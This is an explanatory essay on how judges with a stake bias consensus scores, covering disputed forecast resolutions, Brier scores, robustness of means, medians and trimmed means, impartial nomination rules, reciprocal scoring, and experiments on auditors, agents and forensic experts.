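# Judges with a Stake in the Outcome: Bias in Consensus Scoring, and How Blinding and Independent Grading Limit It

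## What a consensus score is and when a judge has a stake in it

A consensus score is a single score that a panel produces by combining its judges' separate scores. Panels score figure skaters, grant applications and forecasts this way. For forecasts, the judges decide whether a prediction came true. The aggregation rule is the method used to combine the scores (an average, a median, a majority vote, or discussion until everyone agrees). A judge, or grader, is a person or AI model that gives one of the separate scores. A stake is anything a judge gains or loses from the result, and a judge with a stake is called an interested judge.

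Most forecasts don't need a panel of judges, because anyone can check the news to see whether the predicted event, such as rain on Tuesday, happened. A panel is useful when the question's wording is ambiguous, the event only partly happens or the sources conflict.

### Why some forecasts need a ruling

Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, both offered contracts on who would perform in the February 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B appeared and danced, but it was unclear whether she was singing along. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reported that traders had wagered more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market and that Polymarket's contract had more than $10 million in volume. Kalshi called her appearance ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading,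 paying 26 cents to holders of Yes and 74 cents to holders of No, while Polymarket's contract resolved yes. Traders disputed Polymarket's resolution, and a final decision was still pending when Cohen wrote. A Kalshi trader who held Yes complained to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and asked for $3,700.

*Types of specification problems in forecasting*, by Gil, describes an older case in which a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date resolved no, even though the launch happened in time. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense that the missile had left North Korean airspace, and the department would not comment on intelligence matters. Gil also describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat or something similar for under $100. Near the deadline, it was unclear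 what counted as "regularly", as selling or as a restaurant (one candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave the food away). An arbiter settled the bet but was still not certain afterwards that the decision was right.

On forecasting platforms, the decision on how a question came out is called its resolution, and the written rules for that decision are the resolution criteria. More specific criteria don't always help. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from a public forecasting site run by the firm Good Judgment, reasonably points out that many different routes lead to the same large event, and a question narrow enough to spell out one or two of them misses the others. In controversial cases the site may consult outside experts or void the question, and it reserves the final decision for itself. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on how to resolve forecasts, compares the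 problem to accounting. Detailed rules are suitable when the people applying them aren't trusted, while broad principles leave more to those people's judgment. Under either approach someone exercises discretion, whether the rule-writer beforehand or the judge afterward, and a judge's own interests can affect the resolution only where the judge has some discretion.

Metaculus, another large forecasting site, has two labels for questions it cannot settle. It uses "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question isn't. Neither kind of question counts towards anyone's score. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the site's historical annulment rate at about 8%. That figure excludes questions that people argued over but that still ended in a yes or a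 no.

### What one ruling is worth

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the question resolves yes and 0 if it resolves no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the question resolves yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it resolves no. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. This version, from the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, runs from 0 to 1. GJ Open adds the squared errors for both possible answers, so its scores are twice as large (0.08 and 1.28 for the same forecast).

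The difference between the scores under the two rulings is p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p − 1. At 80% that is 0.60 and at 95% it is 0.90. At 50% it is zero, because a forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25 under either ruling. So a ruling matters most to the most confident forecasters, and those on opposite sides of 50% benefit from opposite rulings. A rival who had said 30% would score 0.49 on a yes and 0.09 on a no.

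Track records are often short enough that a single ruling noticeably changes the average score. If a forecaster makes twenty forecasts, all at 80%, and sixteen come true, the average Brier score is 0.16. If a judge changes one of the four misses to a yes, the score improves to 0.13. That change is twice the gap between Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149) when Bosse and colleagues tested AI models as forecasters. Annulling one miss as a defective question helps nearly as much, bringing the average over the remaining nineteen to 0.135. A judge can therefore help the forecaster by finding fault with a question, without claiming that the event happened.

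### Five judges and their stakes

Suppose a company sells forecasts and wants to advertise its record. It gives its last twenty forecasts to a panel of five judges. One forecast gave an 80% chance that a competitor would open in three new cities by the end of December. By then, the competitor had opened in two and was admitting invited customers at a location in a third.

One judge is the employee who wrote that forecast, and her reputation and perhaps her bonus depend on it. Another is a colleague who wrote none of the twenty, but who has his job at stake and feels some loyalty to his coworkers. A third is an investor whose shares are worth more if the record looks good. The other two have no stake, because they are outsiders who hold no shares or bets, and a university picked them and pays them a flat fee. If the company picked and paid them instead, they would have a stake, since they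 might want to be hired again next year.

Stakes much smaller than shares can still worry the people who run forecasting sites. Metaculus asks forecasters who join an argument about a resolution to say how many points they would win if their side prevailed. Only its administrators can resolve questions, and Metaculus tells question writers not to give that authority to themselves or other members. For a few unusually important questions, the criteria name a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to rule. *Systematizing Epistemics* likewise recommends choosing the final decision-maker beforehand. The essay gives practical reasons, but choosing before the event also makes it harder for anyone to pick a judge based on the answer the judge will give.

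Some panels can't separate forecasters from judges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question on which panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of their own panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this roughly as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. A panelist who forecast a late date has some reason to find that the newest system falls short. Others have a stake through their jobs. When the institute introduced the panel, 20 of its 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

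Those 20 are little cause for alarm, since they were about 6% of the panel's 339 experts and the institute found no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry people and those of economists, computer scientists or policy experts. But forecasting is different from voting on whether one's employer has built the thing in question.

### Random error and shared bias

Judges without a stake still make mistakes. One outsider misreads a date, and the other overlooks a news story. These mistakes differ from judge to judge, so averaging is good at removing them.

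Suppose the five judges score how fully each forecast came true on a scale from 0 to 10. Each judge's score is the right answer, plus that judge's lean, plus a random error. If the random errors are independent and typically about 1 point in size, the average of five judges is off by about 0.45 on their account, and the average of twenty by about 0.22. The lean doesn't shrink like that. If both employees and the investor each add 2 points, the panel's average rises by 1.2. A panel of twenty with the same mix of people is also off by 1.2, and its score will look more trustworthy because there are more judges behind it. Metaculus attaches the same condition to the wisdom of crowds: individual biases balance out provided that the whole group doesn't share one. (How much of the lean reaches the final score also depends on the aggregation rule.)

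Judges can share a bias without having a stake. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an AI agent, all running on Gemini 3 Pro, resolve 1,499 forecasting questions. Although the copies disagreed on 131 questions, they would have annulled none, while a human expert who checked a random 100 found three that should have been annulled. The agents tended to take search snippets at face value without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed the source. All five annulments came from a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, used as a tiebreaker. Three judges who think alike therefore provide less evidence than three independent ones, whatever their interests. A stake also gives their shared errors a direction, so the employees and the investor err together in the company's favor.

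### Deliberate shading and sincere belief

The investor could end up voting yes on the three cities in two ways. She may think that a city with only invited customers doesn't count but vote yes anyway, which is deliberate vote-shading. Or she may read the criteria while hoping for a yes, notice that they never define "open", recall that the competitor's press release used that word, and come to believe that yes is correct. In the second case she votes honestly, but her stake has biased her belief.

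*Systematizing Epistemics* mentions pundits who predict something like increased Chinese aggression and then grade themselves highly whatever happens. An outsider can't tell from the grade alone whether they are lying or sincerely believe they were right.

The distinction matters because remedies for one may do nothing for the other. A penalty or a demand for written reasons may deter a judge who deliberately shades her score, but a judge who believes in her score will readily give her reasons. A judge who shades may also adjust her score to what she expects from the others. On a 0-to-10 scale, she might give a 10 to offset low scores from the outsiders, or not bother if she expects to lose regardless, while a sincere judge gives the 7 she believes in. Withholding the information a judge would need to favor her own side should work against both kinds of bias.

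### Blinding, independence and anonymous judges

Blinding means withholding from a judge the facts that would let a stake or a preference influence the score. With forecasts, the most obvious such fact is who made them. Without the name, the colleague can't favour his friend, and an outsider can't go easy on a forecaster she admires. In the example, removing names achieves little by itself because everyone knows that all twenty forecasts came from the company. It would achieve more if the panel graded them mixed in with other firms' forecasts.

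An organiser can also hide the probability from the judge. She doesn't need to know that the forecast was 80% to decide whether the competitor opened in three cities, and if she doesn't know whether it was above or below 50%, she can't work out which ruling improves the score. She may still guess if the company mostly asks about things it expects to happen.

A judge may know which answer helps whom even without knowing the probability. The investor may also own shares in the competitor and know which ruling she would prefer. An organiser cannot always withhold this information. A trader who holds Yes on a contract knows which ruling pays, whatever the organiser deletes from the page. The remedy for such a judge is recusal, which means withdrawing from the case.

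Seeing the other judges' scores can also bias a judge. If the employee who wrote the forecast gives her score first, her colleague knows which score would be loyal, and the outsiders may shift their scores towards hers. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens so that the earliest predictions don't sway later ones, and the same reasoning applies to judges.

Independence concerns what a judge has to gain and who chose and pays the judge, whereas the points above concern what the judge knows. The US Government Accountability Office's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* explains independence as having no personal interest in an audit's outcome. For example, an auditor enrolled in a federal small-business loan programme should not audit that programme. The office has its analysts attest to their independence every two weeks. These requirements don't limit what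 auditors may read, and auditors need to see the books to do their work.

A panel can have blinding without independence, or the reverse. An outsider with no stake may see the forecaster's name, the 80% forecast and everybody else's vote, and may favour the forecaster simply because he likes him. An employee may grade blind but recognise the question from a meeting last January, and his stake can then influence his score as much as if he had not been blinded. Independent grading, in the strict sense, requires judges who have no stake, whom nobody with a stake chose or pays, and who score before they see other scores. It therefore includes blinding to other judges' scores, while other kinds of blinding are optional.

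Keeping the judges' names secret stops the company from pressuring an outside judge or punishing her for voting no, because it can't identify her. But secrecy doesn't change what a judge knows about the forecast or what she owns. An anonymous investor still has her shares, and readers of the score can no longer find out about them.

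## How far a few interested judges can move a consensus score

How far investors with hidden shares can move a consensus score depends partly on how many of them are on the panel. Suppose the panel has n judges and the consensus score is the mean of their scores. If k of the judges each raise their scores by b, the mean rises by kb/n.

The shift depends only on b and on the interested judges' share of the panel, k/n, which is why the panel of twenty was as far off as the panel of five. If the judges' random errors are independent and each has variance σ² (the average squared error), the expected squared error of the consensus is (kb/n)² + σ²/n, and recruiting more judges of the same mix reduces only σ²/n. (If some votes weigh more than others, as in the token-weighted votes that settle some prediction markets, k/n becomes the interested judges' share of the weight.)

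### A worked panel

Suppose six honest judges score a piece of work from 0 to 100 and give it 38, 44, 48, 52, 56 and 62, for a mean of 50. An interested judge joins them who would honestly have said 50 but says 80, so b is 30. The mean rises by 30/7, or 4.3 points, to 54.3. If three such judges join instead, the mean rises from 50 by 90/9, or 10 points, to 60.

If the panel had seventy judges instead of seven, with the same mix of scores, ten of them would say 80 and the mean would still be 54.3. But the margin of error that a reader would calculate from the spread of the scores would fall from about 10 points either side to about 3. With seven judges, a careful reader would still consider 50 a plausible score, but with seventy the data would seem to rule it out, even though 50 is the right answer.

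An organizer who suspects that interested judges are skewing the score can choose a different aggregation rule, usually the median (the middle score) or a trimmed mean (here, the average after dropping the highest and lowest scores).

| Panel | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six honest judges | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Six honest, one at 80 | 54.3 | 52 | 52.4 |
| Six honest, two at 80 | 57.5 | 54 | 57 |
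| Six honest, three at 80 | 60 | 56 | 60.3 |

The median is the hardest to move because it depends on how many judges score above the middle, not on how far above it they score. If the lone interested judge says 100 instead of 80, the mean rises to 57.1 and the median stays at 52. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to pay forecasters when nobody can check the answer, used the median so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't affect the result.

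Interested judges can move the median without giving extreme scores. Three judges who say 57 bring it to 56, just as three who say 80 do, and a 57 doesn't look suspicious. The median also stays within the range of the honest scores only while honest judges are in the majority. If seven interested judges say 80, they outnumber the six honest ones and the median is 80. On the forecasting company's panel of five, interested judges already have a majority, with two employees and an investor. A majority vote on a yes-or-no ruling has the same limit, since it is the median of a list of ones and zeros.

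Trimming the highest and lowest scores handles a single outlier fairly well. It removes the 80 but also the honest 38, so the result is 52.4 instead of 50. It fails against three judges who each give 80, because it removes only one of their scores and the other two count in full. The trimmed mean is then slightly worse than the plain mean of 60, because the two discarded scores, 38 and 80, average 59.

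Trimming more scores doesn't fully fix this. If the organizer drops the three highest and three lowest scores, she removes the whole bloc but also loses 38, 44 and 48. The remaining scores, 52, 56 and 62, have a mean of 56.7. A rule that cuts equally from both ends, as the trimmed mean for the LIBOR interest rate did with banks' submissions, has to discard honest judges' low scores to remove interested judges' high ones. To get back to 50, the organizer would have to know which three judges to drop, and then she could have asked them to withdraw beforehand.

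### When judges hear each other first

The figures above assume that the judges score separately. In an open discussion, an interested judge can also change the honest judges' scores. Suppose she speaks first and says 80, and each of the six honest judges then moves a fifth of the way from his own score towards hers. The 38 becomes 46.4, the 62 becomes 65.6, and the honest judges' average becomes 56. The panel's mean is then 59.4, its median 57.6 and its trimmed mean 57.9. One interested judge who speaks first therefore moves the panel's score about as far as three who score separately, and she moves the median further than they do.

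Suppose k of the n judges on a panel have a stake in the outcome, and each gives a score b points away from the honest judges' initial score. If the honest judges then move a fraction w of the way towards the interested judges' score, the mean shifts by b(k + w(n − k))/n. When w is zero, the shift is kb/n, so a single interested judge has almost no effect on a large enough panel. For example, if 69 judges score 50 and one scores 80, she raises the mean by 0.4 points. If the other 69 each move a fifth of the way towards her score, she raises it by 6.3, and adding more judges who move as far never brings that below 6.

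Trimming after the discussion removes her score of 80 but not its effect on the other judges' scores. The discussion also makes the panel look more certain than it was, because it narrowed the range of the honest scores from 24 points to about 19.

The one-fifth figure is only an illustration. Discussion also has benefits, since an outsider who misread a date can find out. An organizer can keep most of those benefits by collecting a score from everyone before anyone speaks. In one of their tournaments, Karger and colleagues had forecasters work alone for four days before they could read the message boards or see the group's forecasts. Keeping the early scores also lets the organizer see who changed their score and whose score they moved towards.

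### Judges who are also candidates

On some panels, every judge has a stake because the judges evaluate each other. Members of a scientific society may choose a prizewinner from among themselves, and researchers who submit papers to a conference often review the competing papers. Forbidding people to vote for themselves doesn't remove their stake, because a vote for a rival can keep the voter from winning.

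Suppose Clara, David, Emma, Frank and Grace vote for the best forecaster among them, with ties broken alphabetically. Clara thinks David is the best and votes for him, as do Frank and Grace. David and Emma vote for Clara. David wins three votes to two. But if Clara votes for Emma instead, she and David have two votes each, and Clara wins on the tiebreak.

Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, call a rule impartial if a person's vote can never affect whether that person wins. They assume that people are selfish only about winning. Suppose Clara wants the prize, but thinks David should get it if she can't. Under an impartial rule, voting for someone else won't help her win, so she may as well vote for David.

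One simple impartial rule is to choose a default winner in advance and not count their vote. Anyone else who gets a majority of the remaining votes wins the prize, and if no one does, the default winner gets it. Since people can't vote for themselves, their own votes can't affect whether they get a majority. The drawback is that the default winner has no say and may win without a single vote.

Holzman and Moulin prefer a version with districts, which could be fields of research. Anyone who gets a majority within her own district becomes a finalist, and the votes of everyone who isn't a finalist decide which finalist wins. A finalist's vote can't remove a finalist from another district. This version spreads influence much more evenly, but it still needs a default winner in case no district produces a majority.

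Holzman and Moulin prove that no impartial rule can guarantee both that a person everyone else names will win and that a person nobody names will lose. They also prove that an impartial rule that depends only on vote totals must give the prize to the same person whatever the votes are. The organizer therefore has to know who cast each vote, which makes it harder to promise the judges anonymity.

### Choosing winners by random partition

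Districts make a rule impartial, but the winner may not be the person with the most support. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) measured this loss of quality in *Sum of Us*. In their model, each person can approve any number of the others, and the rule must pick a fixed number of winners. They compared the approvals the winners received with those of the most popular set of the same size.

No impartial rule that leaves nothing to chance can guarantee that the winners' approvals add up to any fixed fraction of the best possible total, however small. Suppose there is one prize, Clara approves David, David approves Clara and nobody else approves anyone. If the prize goes to a third person, the winner has no approvals. Otherwise it goes to one of the two, say Clara. If David then withdraws his approval of her, he is the only person with any approvals. But his own ballot can't affect whether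 he wins, so he still loses, and the prize goes to someone with no approvals.

One might expect the problem to disappear when there are many places. With ten candidates and nine places, the rule only has to avoid leaving out the one person who has support. Alon and colleagues show by a counting argument that even this is impossible:

- When nobody approves anyone, one candidate must miss out. Call her Nora.
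- Suppose each of the other nine either approves Nora or approves nobody. That makes 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of ballots. In 511 of them Nora is the only person with support, so she must get a place.
- No other candidate's place can depend on his own ballot. The cases in which he gets in therefore come in pairs, one where he approves Nora and one where he doesn't, and their number is even.
- Adding up the places awarded across all the cases gives 511 plus some even numbers, which is odd. But nine places in each of 512 cases make 4,608, which is even.

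The way out is to use chance. Alon and colleagues' random-partition mechanism works as follows:

1. The organizer assigns each person at random to one of several groups.
2. She discards every approval between two members of the same group.
3. She divides the places among the groups as evenly as she can, and draws lots for any that are left over.
4. Within each group, she gives the places to the people with the most approvals from outside it. If a group has too few people to fill its places, she fills them at random from everyone not yet chosen.

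Clara's approvals now count only for people in other groups, who aren't competing for the places in hers, so she can approve David without hurting her own chances. In an example with six people and two places, the mechanism chooses a pair with four approvals between them, while the best pair has five.

The loss can be larger than that. With two groups, the winners' approvals average at least a quarter of the best possible total. On average, half of the relevant approvals are between members of the same group and aren't counted, and fixing each group's share of the places can halve what remains. The worst case is a single place and a single approval. The approved person wins only if the place goes to her group and her supporter is in the other one, and each of these has about an even chance.

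The loss shrinks when there are more places, because the organizer can use more groups. Fewer approvals are then between members of the same group, and the winners' expected total approaches the maximum. For a single place, Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, found a different random rule whose winner has, on average, at least half as many approvals as the most popular person, which is the most any impartial rule can guarantee.

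It also helps if the number of prizes can vary, which Olckers and Walsh consider crucial in a survey of such rules. *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014) proposes a rule called plurality with runners-up. If the leader is ahead by one vote, a runner-up who voted for the leader also wins a prize. In the contest above, Clara was one vote behind David and had voted for him, so both would win, and she would have no reason to vote for Emma.

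### Friends, coalitions and shared employers

These rules protect against judges who want to win, but they don't stop a judge from helping a friend win. Alon and colleagues also consider people who benefit when somebody they approve of is selected, and their guarantee for the random partition still holds. But that version treats wanting someone to be selected and honestly approving of them as the same thing. It doesn't cover a reviewer who approves her friend's paper despite thinking it is poor, and under a random partition her vote counts in full whenever the two are in different groups.

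Two people can also agree to approve each other. If people are split at random into two groups, the pair has an even chance of being separated, which lets the swap work, and more groups improve their odds. Alon and colleagues show that a rule can do barely better than a lottery if it must prevent any coalition from making all its members better off by lying, even if it only has to resist pairs. With 20 candidates and one place, drawing a name at random picks a winner with, on average, at least a twentieth of the top candidate's approvals, and no rule that resists pairs can guarantee more than a nineteenth. Districts don't help against a large bloc either, because a coalition with a majority in every district can give the prize to whomever it likes, as Holzman and Moulin note.

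Impartial rules work by separating people who compete for a limited number of places. Employees of a company that grades its own forecasts aren't competing in that way, because they all gain when the record as a whole looks good. If the company split them into two groups that graded each other's forecasts, no one would grade their own work, but both groups would still want high grades.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

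The judges discussed so far could examine an outcome or a piece of work, but some forecasts offer neither. People who forecast today how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century will probably not live to collect a prize for accuracy, and nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted.

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with another group's consensus. The organizer recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into groups that work separately, and pays each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to be careful and well informed, her best guess at what they will say is her own best estimate of the truth.

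The game can also settle in other ways. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting pandemic deaths. They can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if their answers match. If all three give the same answer, whichever it is, none of them gains by changing. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million is stable. The argument therefore requires at least one forecaster who does the work regardless of the prize, and the others have to know this.

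Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would have answers by the end of the month, such as the oil price and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. After exclusions, they had 1,284 online participants. They promised one group $100 prizes for the best scores against the real outcomes, and another group the same prizes for coming closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In a control group, they awarded the prizes at random.

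The median participant's standardized error score, where lower is better, was −0.53 when paid for real outcomes, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable. Payment for real outcomes did slightly better on a second measure, which used each participant's whole range of estimates.

This is good evidence that people work harder when someone pays them to predict an expert panel, but weaker evidence for the method as its inventors describe it. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, not split into two groups predicting each other. They may simply have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth.

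A second study did use two groups. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters to estimate US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 with no change of policy and under 13 different policies or bundles of them. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But agreement between teams can't reveal an error that both of them make. The forecasters' median for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the number reported was just under 379,000. (That was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, so they hadn't ruled it out.)

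### When reciprocal scoring fails

Karger and colleagues concede that the method isn't "knave-proof". A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic earns more by matching its optimism than by correcting it. After the COVID-19 tournament, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact belief, though they estimated the average difference at only about 15%.

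People rewarded for matching others may also withhold private knowledge. In Lehmann's example, a woman is paid if she and a stranger label a picture with the same word. She recognizes an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because she doubts that the stranger will know the difference. Reciprocal scoring reduces this problem by using the median of a large group whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. This assumes that the searches are independent, but people who use the same search engine will tend to miss the same articles.

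Forecasters may also jointly put in little effort, or agree on a number with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who belongs to which team and using more than two teams. Anonymity helps somewhat because people can't coordinate with someone they can't identify.

It is hard to tell whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also better at forecasting long-range questions themselves. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked participants to give their own forecasts and predict each other's. Among superforecasters, the 20% who predicted others best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the 20% who did worst put it at 7%. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

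People tend to assume that others agree with them. If most participants gave low estimates, a person with a low estimate would have predicted the others well without understanding their arguments. The result therefore may not mean that those who understood the other side's arguments best found the risk to be low.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for getting people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers, and concluded that the evidence is still too thin to recommend them. He also notes that the schemes assume people care about the reward but not about what anyone does with their answers. That assumption doesn't hold for interested judges, who care how their scores are used.

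In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster reports a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects the other group to say, and she gives the other group more weight when the prize is bigger. Suppose an honest forecaster believes the right score is 50 and faces the nine-judge panel from earlier, where three judges at 80 have pulled the median to 56. With equal weights she reports 53, and a bigger prize moves her report closer to 56.

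The prize may not stop interested judges from inflating their scores either. A judge who inflates her score loses money only if this moves it away from the other group's median, so she loses nothing if the other group has the same stake and inflates its scores by the same amount. Two teams of the forecasting company's employees, each paid to predict the other's grades, could both grade too high and still collect the prize.

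## Laboratory experiments on judges who were given a side

If two teams inflate their grades by the same amount, nobody can detect it from the scores, because nobody knows what scores the employees would have given if they had worked elsewhere. An experimenter can test whether having a side changes judges' scores by assigning sides at random. Any difference in how the two sides then score the same material is due to the assigned side or to chance. The experimenter can also ask for scores in private and pay for accuracy, which helps distinguish judges who deliberately shade their scores from judges who believe them.

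### Auditors told who had hired them

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms to judge five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. In one case, Rogers Communications had paid $200 million for a football team that lost about $5 million a year and whose debts exceeded its assets by $12 million. The company recorded the $212 million difference as goodwill, an asset that represents what a buyer pays beyond a business's measurable worth. The auditors said whether they accepted the company's accounting and what they thought the right figures were. Half were told that they were the company's external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor.

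Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21% (p = .037, which means that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). Over five cases, that is less than half an extra approval per auditor. The company's auditors also gave more favorable figures of their own, but Moore and colleagues report that difference as not significant, with p = .081. (The test statistic they print would give a p-value of about .046, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.)

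One result just inside the usual 5% threshold is modest evidence, but the manipulation that produced it was weak. Only a sentence or so in each case told the auditors whom they worked for, and they never met a client or had to justify an answer. They also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

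The experiment doesn't show whether the auditors believed their answers. Some may have approved doubtful accounting because they thought a company's auditor was supposed to.

### What agents believed in private

Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same packet about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and the seller each gave a public estimate of its value, and each agent either endorsed the client's estimate or suggested changes. The agents also named the most the buyer should consider paying and the least the seller should consider accepting. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price, which determined their earnings.

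Each agent also gave a private valuation, which only the experimenter saw, and was told to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure came within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3. An agent who had been exaggerating only to help the client had no reason to do so here and could miss the bonus by exaggerating.

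The table gives the agents' average valuations in millions of dollars, along with those from a follow-up experiment with another 112 people.

| Valuation | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay experiment: most the buyer should pay | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| Pay experiment: least the seller should accept | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| Pay experiment: private value | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
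| Closeness experiment: most the buyer should pay | 12.2 | 21.4 | 9.2 |
| Closeness experiment: least the seller should accept | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| Closeness experiment: private value | 11.3 | 16.5 | 5.2 |

If the agents had favored their own side only in public, their private figures should have converged near $14 million. In the pay experiment, the private gap was as wide as the public ones. In the closeness experiment it was narrower, but still more than $5 million. Moore and colleagues also paid the buyers and sellers themselves for accurate private valuations in the closeness experiment, and the buyers averaged $11.0 million and the sellers $18.4 million.

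In the pay experiment, agents earned money in one of three ways. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus a commission, which was 50 cents for each $1 million of the sale price for a seller's agent, or 50 cents for each $1 million below $30 million for a buyer's agent. The rest received $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10, as a stand-in for repeat business.

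Pay changed what the agents told their clients. About half of those on a flat fee or commission endorsed the client's estimate unchanged, but only 17% of those hoping for repeat business did. Most of the changes agents suggested made the estimate more extreme, such as by advising a seller to ask for more. In private, however, even the agents on a flat fee made judgements that favoured their clients, and Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in these private judgements between the pay schemes. With 56 agents divided between two sides and three pay schemes, each group had only about nine, so anything short of a large effect of pay on belief could have gone undetected.

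In the closeness experiment, every agent earned a flat $9. Some never met their clients and dealt only with the experimenter. Others sat next to their clients but exchanged only paperwork, and a third group first chatted with their clients for a few minutes about things like hometowns and hobbies. Closeness had no significant effect on the private valuations. The valuations of agents who never met their clients leaned less toward their clients, by $1.4 million on average compared with $3.5 million for the others, but with p = .11 the difference could easily be noise. Having a client was enough to bias an agent, but the experiments were too small to measure what money or friendship added.

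The agents were partly aware that their side had influenced them. In the pay experiment, they rated the bias in their private valuations at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But they underestimated its size. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by $0.9 million, whereas Moore and colleagues report that they exceeded the professors' valuation by $2.9 million. (The averages in the table imply $3.6 million.) Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered theirs by $0.1 million, but they were $4.2 million below the professors' valuation. In the closeness experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, but only 25% were.

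This is fairly strong evidence of sincere bias, but Moore and colleagues acknowledge one weakness. The agents also had to take a public position, and some may have stuck to it in private to avoid contradicting themselves. A chance at $3 may not be enough to make someone willing to look inconsistent in front of an experimenter. But many real judges have also taken public positions, such as an employee who has praised her firm's forecasts to customers.

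The two sides' errors nearly cancel. The midpoint between their average private valuations is $13.7 million in the pay experiment and $13.9 million in the closeness experiment, both close to the professors' $14 million. A panel with equal numbers from each side could therefore judge accurately even with no impartial members, as long as both sides lean equally far. The forecasting company's panel lacks that protection because its interested judges all lean the same way.

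### Reading the case before learning one's side

Moore and colleagues suggest that arguments for one's own side come to mind more easily, and that people who have read something from a partisan point of view can't easily reread it neutrally. If so, it should matter whether a judge learns which side she is on before or after she reads the material.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, describes an experiment in which participants took the part of the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and predicted what a judge would award. Some learned their side before they read the case, and others learned it afterwards. The plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions were further apart when they had learned their side before reading.

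This in effect tests blinding judges to their stake only while they read the evidence. All participants knew their side by the time they made a prediction, so they could have exaggerated deliberately whether they learned it before or after reading. The difference between the groups therefore suggests that much of the bias came from how people read the case, which is consistent with people sincerely believing their predictions.

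An organizer who can't hide the forecast from the judges altogether could at least have them write down what happened, and whether it meets the resolution criteria, before they see the forecast.

### Forensic experts hired by one side

In American courts, the prosecution and the defense often hire their own psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is. These experts tend to give scores that favor the side that hired them. But lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way, so studies of actual cases can show the partiality but not the reason for it, as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes.

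In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) assigned experts to a side at random, so that lawyers could not choose them. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard assessment tools if they would return to score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 came back about three weeks later. A retired lawyer met each of them for 15 minutes and said that he represented the prosecution or the defense, according to the expert's assigned side. The experts believed that they were working on a large legal case, but they were all scoring the same set of old files. Four guessed the truth, and the researchers discarded their data.

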